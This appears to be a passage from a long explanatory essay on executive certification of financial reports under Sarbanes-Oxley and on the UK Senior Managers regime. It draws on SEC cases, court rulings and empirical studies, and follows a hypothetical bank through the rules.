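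The SEC has also tried to hold an employee below the CEO and CFO liable. In 2023 it sued SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had breached, and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, who had signed sub-certifications about security controls. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, including the claims about controls, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

The total number of certification cases is hard to count. The SEC's annual enforcement statistics group cases by subject, such as issuer reporting, rather than by rule, so they do not separately list a section 302 charge that is part of a larger fraud case. Section 906 charges are also hard to count because they usually accompany charges of securities fraud or wire fraud.

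For many executives, the most serious civil sanction is a bar from serving as an officer or director of any public company. Before 2002, the SEC had to show "substantial unfitness" to get one. Congress removed "substantial" and let the SEC impose bars in its own proceedings as well as seek them in court. A false certificate can be evidence of unfitness, according to Carter Ledyard & Milburn.

### Giving back the bonus

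Section 304 applies to the same two officers, regardless of what they signed. If a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and chief financial officer must return any bonus, incentive pay or share awards they received in the 12 months after the company first published the wrong figures. They must also return any profits from selling the company's shares in that period.

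Suppose Calder restates its second-quarter results, and over the following year its finance chief received a $3 million bonus and made $1 million selling shares. Under section 304, he owes the bank $4 million. The division's head, who hid the side letter, owes nothing under that section because it covers only the top two officers.

Congress did not specify whose misconduct counts. The SEC had long held that anyone's does, and in 2009 it sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, for more than $4 million without accusing him of any part in the company's accounting fraud. He settled in 2011 for $2.8 million. In *Jensen*, an appeals court then endorsed the SEC's reading for the first time, as Davis Polk noted, so the officers' own innocence is no defence.

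An honest officer who has to repay a bonus received it for results the company didn't achieve. He isn't accused of lying and keeps the money he earned elsewhere, though having to repay may still seem unfair. The same reasoning supported the Alabama order against Scrushy, which the courts could make without deciding what he knew. A bigger weakness is that only the SEC can enforce section 304, so companies and shareholders cannot sue when it chooses not to.

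Partly for that reason, Congress ordered a second repayment rule in 2010, which stock exchanges have applied since late 2023. After a restatement, listed companies must recover incentive pay that any of their executive officers received over the previous three years, whether or not there was misconduct. They recover only the amount above what the executives would have received under the correct figures, whereas section 304 requires repayment of the whole bonus.

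### Why a signature does not prove scienter

Investors who lose money on a false report generally sue under Rule 10b-5, since neither certificate itself lets them sue. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires their complaint to state particular facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter. The Supreme Court ruled in *Tellabs* (2007) that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Investors must meet this standard before they can demand the company's internal documents.

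A certificate seems to make scienter easier to prove, because the officer has stated that she reviewed the report and set up controls to bring her the facts. A pension fund made this argument against NDC Health, a healthcare technology company. The fund alleged that NDC had made its revenue look higher by pushing distributors to take more software than they could sell, and it cited the officers' certificates as signs of scienter.

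In *Garfield v. NDC Health Corporation*, Judge Alarcón (2006) rejected this argument for the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. If signing were enough, he reasoned, investors could establish scienter after every accounting error at a public company, because the officers always sign. That would destroy the 1995 requirement, which Congress had shown no sign of wanting to change. A certificate therefore counts as evidence of scienter only if the officer was "severely reckless" in signing, meaning glaring irregularities or other "red flags" gave her reason to suspect the accounts were wrong.

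The fund's evidence did not reach that level. Amounts owed to one NDC unit had grown from $200,000 to almost $11 million in about 18 months. Alarcón found this growth "somewhat alarming" but not untrue or misleading in itself. The fund also said that executives had discussed the problem at monthly meetings, but it did not say what anyone had said or to whom.

The fund weakened its own case by appealing instead of amending its complaint. NDC had announced a restatement in January 2005, and the trial judge gave the fund permission to add it, but the fund didn't, so the appeals court had to ignore it. The reasoning also has a gap, because the fund relied on the promises about review and controls in section 302, while the judge looked for congressional intent in section 906, which doesn't mention controls. His worry about every accounting error would still apply to section 302, though less strongly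 to an officer who vouched for controls she knew had failed.

Other courts have mostly followed *Garfield*. The Fifth Circuit did so in 2007, when it found that investors in an electrical contractor had not connected the officers' statements about controls to the accounting problems. In an earlier case about the security company WatchGuard, a trial judge accepted that Congress had wanted to stop officers from deliberately staying ignorant, but he still required investors to plead facts showing that an officer knew of the problems or had recklessly avoided learning of them. Carter Ledyard & Milburn describe both rulings and cite a case against the chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor in which certificates combined with other allegations were enough.

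So if investors sued Calder, they would do better to quote the finance manager's original exception than the certificate. If the chief executive had read his three sentences about the side letter and signed anyway, the certificate would help show that she had ignored a warning. But the exception is an internal document, so investors would have trouble getting it unless somebody leaked it or the SEC published it first.

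### Do prosecutors need the certificate at all?

Critics often say section 906 adds little, because anyone who knowingly certifies a false report has probably committed securities fraud already. For lies about numbers, this is mostly right. Prosecutors convicted Ebbers for a fraud that came to light before section 906 existed. Under section 906, prosecutors don't have to prove a scheme to defraud, but they still have to prove knowledge, which is the hardest part. The jury that cleared Scrushy of false certification also cleared him of the other 35 counts, so a better-worded certificate probably wouldn't have changed the verdict.

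In *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions*, Lacey, George and Stoltenberg (2005) point out that a 1977 law passed after the Lockheed bribery scandal already required companies to keep accurate books and maintain accounting controls. In 2002, they write, Congress put the burden on chief executives personally.

The criticism is weaker for statements about controls. In the QSGI case the SEC had no false profit figure, and without the certificates it would have had far less to allege was false. The certificate also seems to have mattered inside HealthSouth well before any trial. People who had gone along with the fraud for years began to refuse in the summer of 2002, and Reeves reported that things were unravelling amid pressure from the new Act. Its effect is hard to separate from the general alarm after Enron and WorldCom, and Smith did eventually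 sign. But within a year he was a prosecution witness, which he might not have become if nobody had asked him to sign.

### Should reckless signing be a crime?

Section 906 does not cover an officer who suspects that a figure is wrong and signs without asking. Extending it to recklessness would remove the incentive to stay ignorant and make cases less dependent on accomplices' testimony. The Justice Department alleged that internal reports showing HealthSouth's true results went to Scrushy regularly. Even a jury that distrusted every finance chief might have concluded from those reports that he saw a serious risk and ignored it. Severe recklessness is already enough for civil fraud, and Britain has long made it a crime to recklessly mislead a financial regulator.

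The reply is that almost every large company's report contains something a careful officer might have questioned. Once a figure turns out to be wrong, a warning in the file looks much more obvious than it did when she read it among a hundred other items that week. An officer who fears prison for a bad judgement may demand so many sub-certifications that she learns less from them, or may keep risky questions out of writing. Judges in criminal cases can already tell jurors to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which catches some of the worst offenders.

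The argument for a crime of recklessness is stronger if prosecutors must prove that the officer was actually aware of the risk, and if the maximum sentence is well below the one for knowing falsehood. It is weak if "reckless" comes to mean only that the officer should have known. The judge's test in *Garfield*, which covers an officer who "should have suspected" a misstatement, shows how easily that could happen. That test may be reasonable for deciding who pays investors, but it is a poor basis for sending someone to prison.

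### What the company and its insurers pay

An officer who faces one of these cases rarely pays the full cost herself. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a company may cover an officer's legal fees, settlements and even fines if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving its interests. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to believe her conduct was unlawful. The company can pay her lawyers during the case if she promises to repay the money should she turn out not to qualify. If she wins, it must cover her reasonable defence costs. HealthSouth was a Delaware company, so Scrushy could claim his legal fees from it after his acquittal.

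Directors' and officers' insurance reimburses the company for what it pays on an officer's behalf, and pays the officer directly if the company is bankrupt or the law forbids it to help. Policies normally cover defence costs, settlements and damages. They exclude deliberate fraud and illegal profits, but usually only after a court has made a final finding. Most investor suits settle before that point, so an officer who did commit fraud may still be covered. The settlement money comes from the insurer and the company, so shareholders often pay for their own compensation.

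SEC penalties are harder to pass on to an insurer or the company. Insurance policies often exclude fines, and the SEC's settlements usually require the officer to promise not to seek reimbursement for a penalty. The limits on bonus repayments are stricter. In *Cohen v. Viray*, a 2010 case about the body armour maker DHB Industries, the appeals court in New York rejected a settlement under which the company would have protected two officers from section 304 claims. The newer exchange rules also forbid companies from reimbursing executives for recovered pay or paying for insurance that covers it. An executive may still be able to buy that insurance with her own money.

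## Did officer certification make US filings more accurate?

Suppose Calder's annual report contained fewer errors in 2005 than in 2001. Its officers had started signing certificates in between, but other things had changed too. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting work to the companies they audited. From late 2004, larger companies' auditors also had to report on internal controls. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest audit firms, collapsed, and its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts. Executives also saw some of their peers arrested on television. Any of these changes could have made Calder's report more accurate, even if its officers had never signed a certificate.

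Nobody ran a clean test of whether certification made filings more accurate. Such a test would have compared two groups of similar companies under the same audit rules, with officers signing certificates in only one group. The SEC could have assigned companies to the groups by lottery and kept the groups separate for a few years. Researchers would then have needed re-audits of a random sample from each group to find false reports, including those nobody had caught. Congress removed the comparison group when it extended certification to every reporting company within weeks of the SEC's first order.

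Engebretson and Meier (2011), in *The Perceived Effectiveness of the Officer Certification Requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley*, wrote that one of the best measures of the requirement's effectiveness would be the number of fraudulent statements before and after it was introduced. They couldn't use this measure because companies hide fraud and misstatements can go unnoticed for years, so they surveyed accounting educators, public accountants, internal auditors, bankers and financial analysts instead. The bankers had little confidence that certification would improve corporate reporting, while the educators were much more positive. The bankers' doubts deserve some weight because bankers rely on these reports when they lend money, but they were giving an opinion and had no more access to hidden fraud than anyone else.

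### Share prices in the summer of 2002

The SEC's order of June 2002 was the closest thing to an experiment. It covered only large companies, and the SEC published the date on which each one certified. Several groups of researchers therefore ran event studies, in which they estimated how much a company's share price would normally have changed that day, given the market's movement, and subtracted that from the actual change. For example, if Calder's shares normally move in line with the market but rise 1.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, their abnormal return is 0.5%.

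*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2002) studied 688 companies with a certification deadline of 14 August. It found no significant abnormal return when companies certified, and none just after the deadline for those that had failed to. It also found no unusual trading volume or volatility, and called certification a "non-event" for both groups. Yeager, in *FSU researcher*, reports Haslem's explanation that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". This is plausible for the companies that missed the deadline, since all of them were bankrupt or had well-publicised accounting problems.

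Paul Griffin and David Lont disagreed in *Taking the Oath*, their study of 645 of the same companies, which Griffin sent to the SEC in May 2003 (Griffin 2003). They measured how far each share price moved relative to the market, regardless of direction. If half the companies gain 2% and the other half lose 2%, the average return is zero even though investors have reacted strongly.

They compared the 2002 movements with those of the same companies around equivalent filings from 1995 to 2001. Prices moved more than usual around three public dates: when the order took effect, when Congress passed the Act, and when the SEC proposed extending certification to all companies. Prices also moved more than usual around certificates filed on 14 August, but not around those filed on other days.

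Griffin and Lont had several objections to the earlier study, by Bhattacharya and his colleagues. It compared volatility on the certification day with an average that included that day and the days around it, which makes a jump harder to see. It did not allow for companies that announced their profits on the same dates. It also compared companies that had certified with companies that had not yet certified, although most of the second group would do so eventually, and investors might already have drawn conclusions about them from the early filers.

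These are reasonable criticisms, but the result that replaced the "non-event" is not very strong either. When Griffin and Lont compared each company with its own industry instead of the whole market, the effect on 14 August shrank by more than a quarter, and its p-value rose from below 0.01 to 0.06, just outside the usual 5% threshold. When Congress passed the Act, investors could have been reacting to any part of it. Griffin also told the SEC that the extra volatility probably reflected uncertainty, possibly even confusion, about what the new rules would cost, which would mean that investors noticed certification but were not reassured by it.

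The clearest positive result comes from banks, whose loans are hard for outsiders to value. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle 2005) looked at 40 of the 44 bank holding companies covered by the order. All 40 certified by the deadline, and on the day they did, their shares rose an average of 0.2% to 0.3% more than expected, which was not statistically significant.

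Hirtle then divided the banks by certification date. Those that certified by 9 August gained 0.8% to 1%, and the first two, North Fork and Hibernia, gained more than 2% on 31 July. Banks that had not yet certified also rose that day, by about 0.5% or slightly more. Her explanation was that once two banks had signed, investors guessed that the others would too. Adding the return on 31 July to the return on each bank's own certification day gave an average gain of 0.85% to 1%, or up to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion. The gains tended to be larger at banks whose assets were harder for outsiders to judge.

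Hirtle checked whether something other than certification had lifted bank shares. Many of the banks had filed a quarterly report on the same day as the certificate, but share prices rose at least as much at the 15 that had not. Shares in the next 25 largest banks, which were too small to be covered by the order, did not react significantly on the days when the larger banks certified.

That last comparison is good but not perfect. Section 906 was already in force, so officers of the smaller banks also had to certify their August quarterly reports, and Hirtle was comparing banks under two certification requirements with banks under one. Her results were also significant only after she split the banks by date or added the returns of 31 July. She had a sensible reason for doing this, but a researcher who tries several ways of dividing 40 companies will sometimes find a pattern by chance.

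*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), published in *The Accounting Review*, looks at certifying companies in general, not just banks. It reports positive abnormal returns on average and attributes them to investors having more faith in the companies' disclosures. Researchers who studied the same order thus disagree even about whether the average company's shares reacted.

The disagreement has limited bearing on accuracy, because officers were swearing to reports that their companies had mostly already published, and signing changed none of the numbers. A rise in the share price shows that investors thought better of the company, perhaps because they had feared it would refuse to sign, but they could have been wrong about it. HealthSouth's finance chief certified a false report that August, and an event study would count his signature the same as an honest one.

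A company's share price can also fall when its filings become more accurate. If Calder's chief executive had checked the property loans before signing and admitted to the missing $360 million, certification would have worked as Congress intended, and the shares would have fallen. Griffin and Lont noted that few companies made such admissions in 2002. Either most reports were roughly right, or officers who knew otherwise signed anyway.

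### Certified and uncertified profits in India

India allows a comparison that is no longer possible in the United States. Its Companies Act of 2013 required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify annual accounts but not quarterly results. In *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, Shette and Kuntluru (2025) examined 4,128 listed companies for two years before the law and two years after.

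They looked for signs that companies were rounding their profits up, a small and common kind of dishonesty. A company that earned 298 million rupees may be tempted to add 2 million and report 300 million. If many companies do this, too many profit figures will have zero as their second digit and too few will have nine. Benford's law, a formula for how often each digit appears in many kinds of naturally varying data, puts the normal rates at about 12% for a second-digit zero and 8.5% for a nine.

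Annual profits departed from these rates by a statistically significant amount before the law, but not afterwards. Quarterly profits, which nobody had to certify, showed no such improvement. Shette and Kuntluru concluded that certification had raised the quality of annual earnings and recommended extending it to quarterly ones.

This design is closer to the clean test than anything available for the United States, because the same companies produced both sets of figures under the same managers. But the certificate isn't the only difference between the two sets. Auditors examine annual accounts much more thoroughly than quarterly ones, and the 2013 law also tightened the rules on auditors, which would improve the annual figures first. Also, a gap that is statistically significant in one period and not in the next may have shrunk only slightly, from just above the threshold to just below it.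 Finally, rounding 298 up to 300 is very different from inventing $2.7 billion of income, so the result provides little evidence about whether a certificate stops serious fraud.

*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) reports that companies that certified before they had to were less likely to push their earnings upwards. But honest managers are presumably more willing to volunteer a signature, so the certificate could have identified careful companies without making any company more careful. A compulsory certificate can't identify them this way, because everybody has to sign it.

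### What happened to the accounts after 2002

Accounting researchers mostly compared American companies before and after the Act. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) reports that Lobo and Zhou (2006) studied whether the certification requirement had made financial reporting more conservative, and found that reporting had become more conservative. Conservative accounting means recognising bad news sooner than good news. Officers who fear prison for overstating profits but not for understating them have a reason to prefer it.

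But conservative figures are not necessarily more accurate. If Calder expected to lose $400 million on its property loans and reported $500 million to be safe, the report would still be wrong. Since nearly every listed company began certifying at the same time, comparing the years before and after cannot separate the effect of certification from that of the rest of the Act.

Cohen and colleagues studied 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005 to see how much managers manipulated profits, by changing either the accounts or the business itself. They did not try to isolate the effect of certification.

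For the accounts, they used accruals, the part of profit that has not yet arrived or left as cash. If a manufacturer ships $5 million of goods in December and the customer will pay in March, the sale counts towards this year's profit but the money comes next year. Accruals are a normal part of accounting, but they involve judgement, and an optimistic manager can use them to raise profit. The researchers estimated the normal level for each industry in each year with a version of the Jones model, a standard equation in accounting research:

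total accruals / assets = a × (1 / assets) + b × (change in revenue / assets) + c × (property, plant and equipment / assets) + error

"Assets" here means total assets at the end of the previous year. They used the estimates of *a*, *b* and *c* to predict each company's normal accruals. For this prediction, they subtracted growth in unpaid customer bills from the revenue term, because managers can inflate sales by recording ones that customers haven't yet paid for. Discretionary accruals are the difference between actual and predicted accruals. A large positive or negative figure suggests that managers have been adjusting the accounts.

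Discretionary accruals grew steadily from 1987, jumped in 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after the Act. Most of the fall was in accruals that had raised profits, as a law against inflated earnings should cause. The measure also fits the known cases, since all but one of the companies in the big accounting scandals ranked near the very top by size of discretionary accruals in 2000 and 2001.

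But the score is imprecise, because an honest company having a terrible year can look like a manipulator. Cohen and colleagues examined the accounts of 12 companies with very high scores. More than half had taken large write-downs or restructuring charges, and the rest had merger costs or fast-growing inventory and customer debts.

To measure changes in the business itself, they looked for unusually low operating cash flow, unusually high production costs and unusually low spending on items such as research and advertising. Production costs matter because a company can raise its reported profit by making more than it sells. Suppose a toaster factory has fixed costs of $10 million and sells a million toasters a year. If it makes exactly a million, each carries $10 of fixed cost. If it makes 1.25 million, each carries $8, so the cost of the million it sells falls by $2 million and profit rises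 by the same amount. The other 250,000 toasters sit in a warehouse. Nothing in the accounts is false, but the company has wasted money making toasters it may never sell.

This sort of behaviour increased after 2002. Companies that only just made a profit, or only just beat last year's profit or the analysts' forecast, relied less on accruals and more on changes to the business than similar companies had before the Act. In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), which Cohen and colleagues cite, 80% of managers said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even at some cost to the company.

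A chief executive who cuts research spending to hit her earnings target can truthfully sign both officer certificates, because the report describes what the company actually spent. If she would otherwise have manipulated accruals, the report is more accurate, but shareholders may still be worse off.

The paper acknowledges that it cannot tell whether the Act or the scandals and prosecutions reduced accrual manipulation. The timing of the switch to real manipulation also does not fit the Act neatly, because the paper's combined measure of real manipulation was already above trend in 2000 and 2001, before certification began.

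Later researchers have not fully confirmed the pattern. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but found that both trends depended on some analytical choices. They also found that companies traded one method for the other less after the Act than before it, and described their direct replication as having "mixed success". *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* departs further from the original findings. It reports that both kinds of manipulation fell at first, but accrual manipulation later returned to its old level while real manipulation stayed lower. If that is right, whatever initially deterred accrual manipulation did not last, even though officers were still signing certificates every quarter. Certification alone was evidently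 not enough to keep accrual manipulation down.

### Why restatements are a poor measure of honesty

Restatements seem to be a more direct test, since the company itself has admitted that its published accounts were wrong. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used records of restatements by large US companies from 1997 to 2005, excluding simple clerical errors. In an average year, 13% of the companies published accounts that they later restated. The share rose over the period, which Dyck, Morse and Zingales thought might reflect more complicated accounting rules.

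Yearly counts of restatement announcements kept rising until about 2006 and then fell for most of the following decade. They jumped again in 2021, when SEC staff questioned how companies created to buy other companies were accounting for warrants, a type of option on their shares. Hundreds of these companies restated, mostly over the same technical point, so the jump is not evidence that American executives had become less honest.

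The number of restatements can rise because companies make more errors or because more of the errors are caught. If 10 out of 100 companies misstate their accounts and a third of them are caught, there will be about three restatements. If a reform then cuts the number of offenders to eight but auditors start to catch half of them, there will be four, even though fewer companies misstated their accounts. The rise after 2002 may well have happened this way, since auditors were testing controls for the first time and officers had just begun to certify the figures personally. The fall after 2006 is just as hard to interpret, because it could reflect better accounts or less searching.

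To get round this, researchers need to know what share of frauds come to light. Dyck and colleagues estimated it from the collapse of Arthur Andersen. The basic equation is simple:

share of companies committing fraud = share caught committing fraud / chance that a fraud gets caught

The share of companies caught committing fraud is public, but the chance of a fraud being caught is normally unknown. About a fifth of large companies had used Arthur Andersen as their auditor, and after the Enron scandal broke, new auditors, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share falls) went through those companies' accounts. The researchers looked only at frauds that had begun before this scrutiny, so it could not have deterred them. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, an assumption that earlier studies supported. If the scrutiny exposed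 every fraud at Andersen's former clients, and frauds came to light only a third as often at other companies, then the chance of detection in normal times was about a third.

The best estimate was that 33% of frauds were detected, with a range of 24% to 45%. The estimate varied with the definition of fraud, from 29% for frauds that auditors exposed to 52% for cases in which the SEC took accounting enforcement action. The people searching for fraud at Andersen's clients probably missed some, so the true detection rate may be lower. The 33% estimate implies that about 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%. "Fraud" here includes alleged fraud, because companies nearly always settle before a court rules on intent.

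All these frauds began before the Act, so the estimate provides a baseline but doesn't show whether certification worked. Dyck and colleagues put the annual cost of fraud in 2004 at $254 billion, compared with an estimated $19.9 billion a year for complying with the Act. They calculated that the Act would break even if it cut the share of companies starting a fraud by only one percentage point. But a fall from 10% to 9% would be very hard to detect when two-thirds of frauds stay hidden.

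Counting misstatements also ignores their size. According to *Fraud Power Laws*, the largest 20% of known misstatements that inflated income account for 92% of the total amount misstated. A law that prevented one fraud the size of HealthSouth's each year would save investors far more than a law that prevented fifty small errors, even though the second law would reduce the count by more.

Cunningham (2025) told a House committee that restatements "remain common" and that reporting quality had not kept pace with the effort companies put into compliance. He blamed a system in which companies design controls to satisfy auditors instead of to work well. He may be right about the controls, but the fact that restatements are common doesn't establish it, because the number of restatements depends on how many errors are caught as well as how many are made.

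### Companies that admitted their controls were weak

Researchers can test statements about controls more directly, because a restatement often reveals whether the controls were working. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examines the section 404 reports that companies published with figures they later restated. These companies were all later found to have had material weaknesses in their controls at the time of the error.

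Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and the share reporting a weakness had fallen over time. Auditors were no more reliable, since they had signed off on the same reports. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were larger, needed to raise money or paid their auditors more for other services. They were more likely to report one if they had recently changed managers or auditors, perhaps because a new finance chief can attribute the weakness to a predecessor.

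Section 404 reports are not officer certificates, but the chief executive and finance chief certify the annual reports that contain them. Many of these officers probably signed in good faith, because nobody had found the weakness yet. Hindsight also makes controls look worse, since it is hard for a company to argue that its procedures worked when it has just restated its accounts. Still, in about two-thirds of cases the signatures gave investors no advance warning. Rice and Weber caution that the proportion might differ for companies whose weak controls never led to a restatement.

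Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had reported weak controls beforehand, according to the American Accounting Association's summary, *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Of the other 525, 314 admitted to weak controls once they restated.

The researchers expected the silent companies to fare worse, or at least no better. Instead the candid ones were more likely to suffer:

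| What happened after the restatement | How much more likely at companies that had reported weak controls |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action by investors | 5–10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15–26% |
| New auditor | 6–9% |

To check whether companies that had reported weak controls simply had bigger problems, the researchers allowed for the size of the misstatement, how long it had lasted and how the share price reacted. Those companies still did no better, even when the researchers looked only at misstatements that seemed deliberate. Their explanation is that a manager who has reported weak controls can no longer plausibly say that she didn't know about them. She needs that excuse under US law because *Garfield* made "red flags" the test for scienter in investor suits, and a published admission of weak controls is a major one.

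However, the figures probably overstate the penalty for honesty, because they cover only companies that restated. A company that reports a weakness and then fixes it may never publish a wrong number, so it would not appear in the sample. Calder's chief executive should compare reporting the weakness today with hiding it, before she knows how things will turn out. Reporting might still be safer, but an officer who watches her peers will mostly see the cases that went wrong, and from those she would learn to say as little as possible.

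This affects the certificate more than the size of any fine does. Officers are supposed to report weaknesses in their own controls, but the SEC has rarely taken action over false statements about controls, as it did in the QSGI case. Investors and regulators seem to have put more pressure on the officers who did report weaknesses. Weber thought this might help explain why companies had reported fewer and fewer of them since the first years of the Act, a decline that had puzzled regulators.

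### Separating the certificate from the Act

Much of the disagreement over whether Sarbanes-Oxley worked comes from treating evidence about one part of the law as evidence about another. The table sorts the main studies by what they can show about the effect of officer certification.

| Study | Which part of the law it concerns | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | The certificate, through share prices | Investors already knew who would sign; the test may have missed a small reaction |
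| Griffin and Lont | The certificate and the Act together, through share prices | Uncertainty about the cost of the new rules |
| Hirtle | The certificate, at banks | Chance, in a small sample divided by date |
| Shette and Kuntluru | The certificate, in India | Stricter audits of annual accounts |
| Lobo and Zhou | The certificate in intention, the whole Act in practice | Every other change in 2002 |
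| Cohen and colleagues | The whole Act | The scandals and prosecutions |
| Rice and Weber | Section 404 reports | Weaknesses that nobody had found at the time |
| Dyck and colleagues | None; the frauds came before the Act | Andersen's clients may have differed from other companies |

Only the Indian study measures how certification affects the quality of published figures by comparing certified and uncertified cases, and its evidence concerns rounding. The American share-price studies isolate the signature's effect fairly well, but they measure investors' confidence. The American accounting studies come closer to measuring accuracy but cannot isolate that effect.

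The best guess seems to be that officer certification made US filings modestly more accurate. It led companies to set up disclosure committees and sub-certification, and it would be odd if all that checking caught nothing. At Calder, it would catch a side letter. But the evidence is too weak to put a number on the improvement, and researchers have not shown either that certification ended American accounting fraud or that it achieved nothing.

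## How the UK assigns responsibility to named senior managers

Both American certificates concern what Calder Bank tells investors. The bank also regularly sends its supervisors in London confidential returns about its capital, its bad loans and the cash it could raise in an emergency. No officer certifies these returns under Sarbanes-Oxley. If one is false, British regulators first ask who was in charge of producing it.

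At Calder that is the head of regulatory reporting. At most banks she would work for the finance chief, who would be the senior manager responsible for the returns, and she would not need approval herself. But Calder runs its returns as a separate department, and she reports on them directly to the board. She therefore holds the "other overall responsibility" role, or SMF18, which is for the most senior person in charge of an area that no other senior manager covers.

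She deals with two regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

### From application to departure

Calder first has to satisfy itself that she is honest, competent and financially sound. It runs a criminal record check and asks her employers of the past six years for references. Then it applies to the FCA, which approves people for SMF18. She cannot start until the FCA agrees. By law, the FCA has three months to decide. When it announced this year's first reforms, the FCA (2026) reported deciding 94.7% of applications within two months.

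If her predecessor had fallen ill without warning, she could have stepped in at once under the "12-week rule". Until April 2026, Calder would have had to get her approved within 12 weeks. Now it only has to apply within that time, and she can carry on until the regulator decides. In return, the stricter conduct rules for senior managers apply to stand-ins too.

Her team compiles the returns, but most of the numbers come from other departments. If the statement of responsibilities in her application makes her responsible for "compiling regulatory returns", she can argue that the treasurer is responsible for a wrong number from the treasury department. She can't argue this if the statement makes her responsible for "the accuracy of regulatory returns, including controls over data from other departments".

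The bank also keeps a management responsibilities map, a single document showing what each senior manager is responsible for, who reports to whom and which committees make decisions. A regulator can compare the map with the individual statements to find responsibilities that no one has been assigned. At Calder, a gap is most likely where the treasury department hands its figures to her team.

Once in post, she has to follow two sets of conduct rules. The basic rules, which apply to almost all staff, require integrity, due care and openness with regulators, among other things. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their area effectively and ensure it complies with the rules. They must delegate only to suitable people, oversee those people, and tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. A regulator can punish her for breaking a conduct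 rule even if the bank itself broke none.

A bank has to take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information she needs for the job, usually in a handover note from her predecessor. If the note warns that one regulatory return depends on a spreadsheet that only one analyst understands, she can't later say she didn't know. If her predecessor knew about the spreadsheet and left it out of the note, he may have to explain why.

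When she leaves, Calder tells the FCA, and her next employer in the industry asks for a reference. Firms should now reply within four weeks instead of six. According to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*, the FCA's new guidance is that when someone leaves before an investigation into them has finished, the old employer should consider mentioning suspected misconduct only if it is material and properly grounded. Regulators can still act against her after she leaves, generally for up to six years after they learn of misconduct.

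### The duty of responsibility

In March, Calder files a return showing £4 billion of government bonds that it could sell quickly in a crisis. But it has already pledged £900 million of them to another lender, so it could not sell those. To hold the reporting head liable under the duty of responsibility, a regulator would have to prove four things.

| What the regulator must prove | The evidence at Calder |
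|---|---|
| She was a senior manager of the bank | The FCA approved her in January |
| The bank broke a regulatory requirement | The return overstated its available bonds by £900 million |
| She was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred | Her statement of responsibilities and the map |
| She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach, or to stop it continuing | In dispute |

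The first three can mostly be settled from documents, so nearly all the argument is about the fourth. The regulator applies a negligence standard. It compares her with a competent person in the same job, and doesn't need to show that she lied or even knew about the pledged bonds. It can fine her, censure her publicly, restrict her approval or ban her from the industry.

The regulators publish long lists of what they consider when judging reasonable steps, including what she knew or should have known. Suppose an analyst had emailed her in February to say that the total might include pledged bonds. If she asked for a reconciliation, set a deadline and followed up, she probably took reasonable steps even though the March figure was wrong. If she forwarded the email to a colleague to look at and then forgot about it, she probably didn't.

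She may also delegate the bond figures to a specialist, provided she had good reason to trust him and checked his work from time to time. Her case is weaker if he had already made two similar errors. Regulators also consider whether she took expert advice, whether she followed the bank's own procedures, and how large and complex the business was. If she had asked the board for a better system and it had refused, that would help her case and might count against somebody else.

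Time in the role also matters. When the regulators decided to apply the senior manager conduct rules to stand-ins, one respondent objected that holding them to the same standard as permanent managers was unreasonable. The PRA replied in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) that it already considers how long someone has been in the role and how much time they had to act. A reporting head might reasonably not have reached the bond spreadsheet after ten weeks in the role, but she would not have that excuse after two years.

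Regulators also say they will judge her on what she could have known at the time, not with hindsight. This is hard to do, because everyone judging her will know that the February email turned out to be right.

The regulators had brought no cases under the duty by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *The King’s Speech*, though they can act against much the same conduct through the senior manager conduct rules.

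### Why managers don't have to prove their innocence

Parliament first enacted a harsher rule, the "presumption of responsibility", in a 2013 Act. Under it, the reporting head would have been guilty of misconduct once the regulator proved the first three elements, unless she could show that she had taken reasonable steps. The government announced in October 2015 that it would replace the presumption with today's duty, and Parliament did so in May 2016, before the presumption had applied to anyone.

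Supporters of the presumption argued that a manager knows best what she did to prevent a breach. She can produce the emails and minutes, while an investigator has to reconstruct her decisions years later. They also argued that without the presumption, senior bankers might again escape punishment, as they had after the financial crisis. Critics called its removal a concession to lobbying by the banks.

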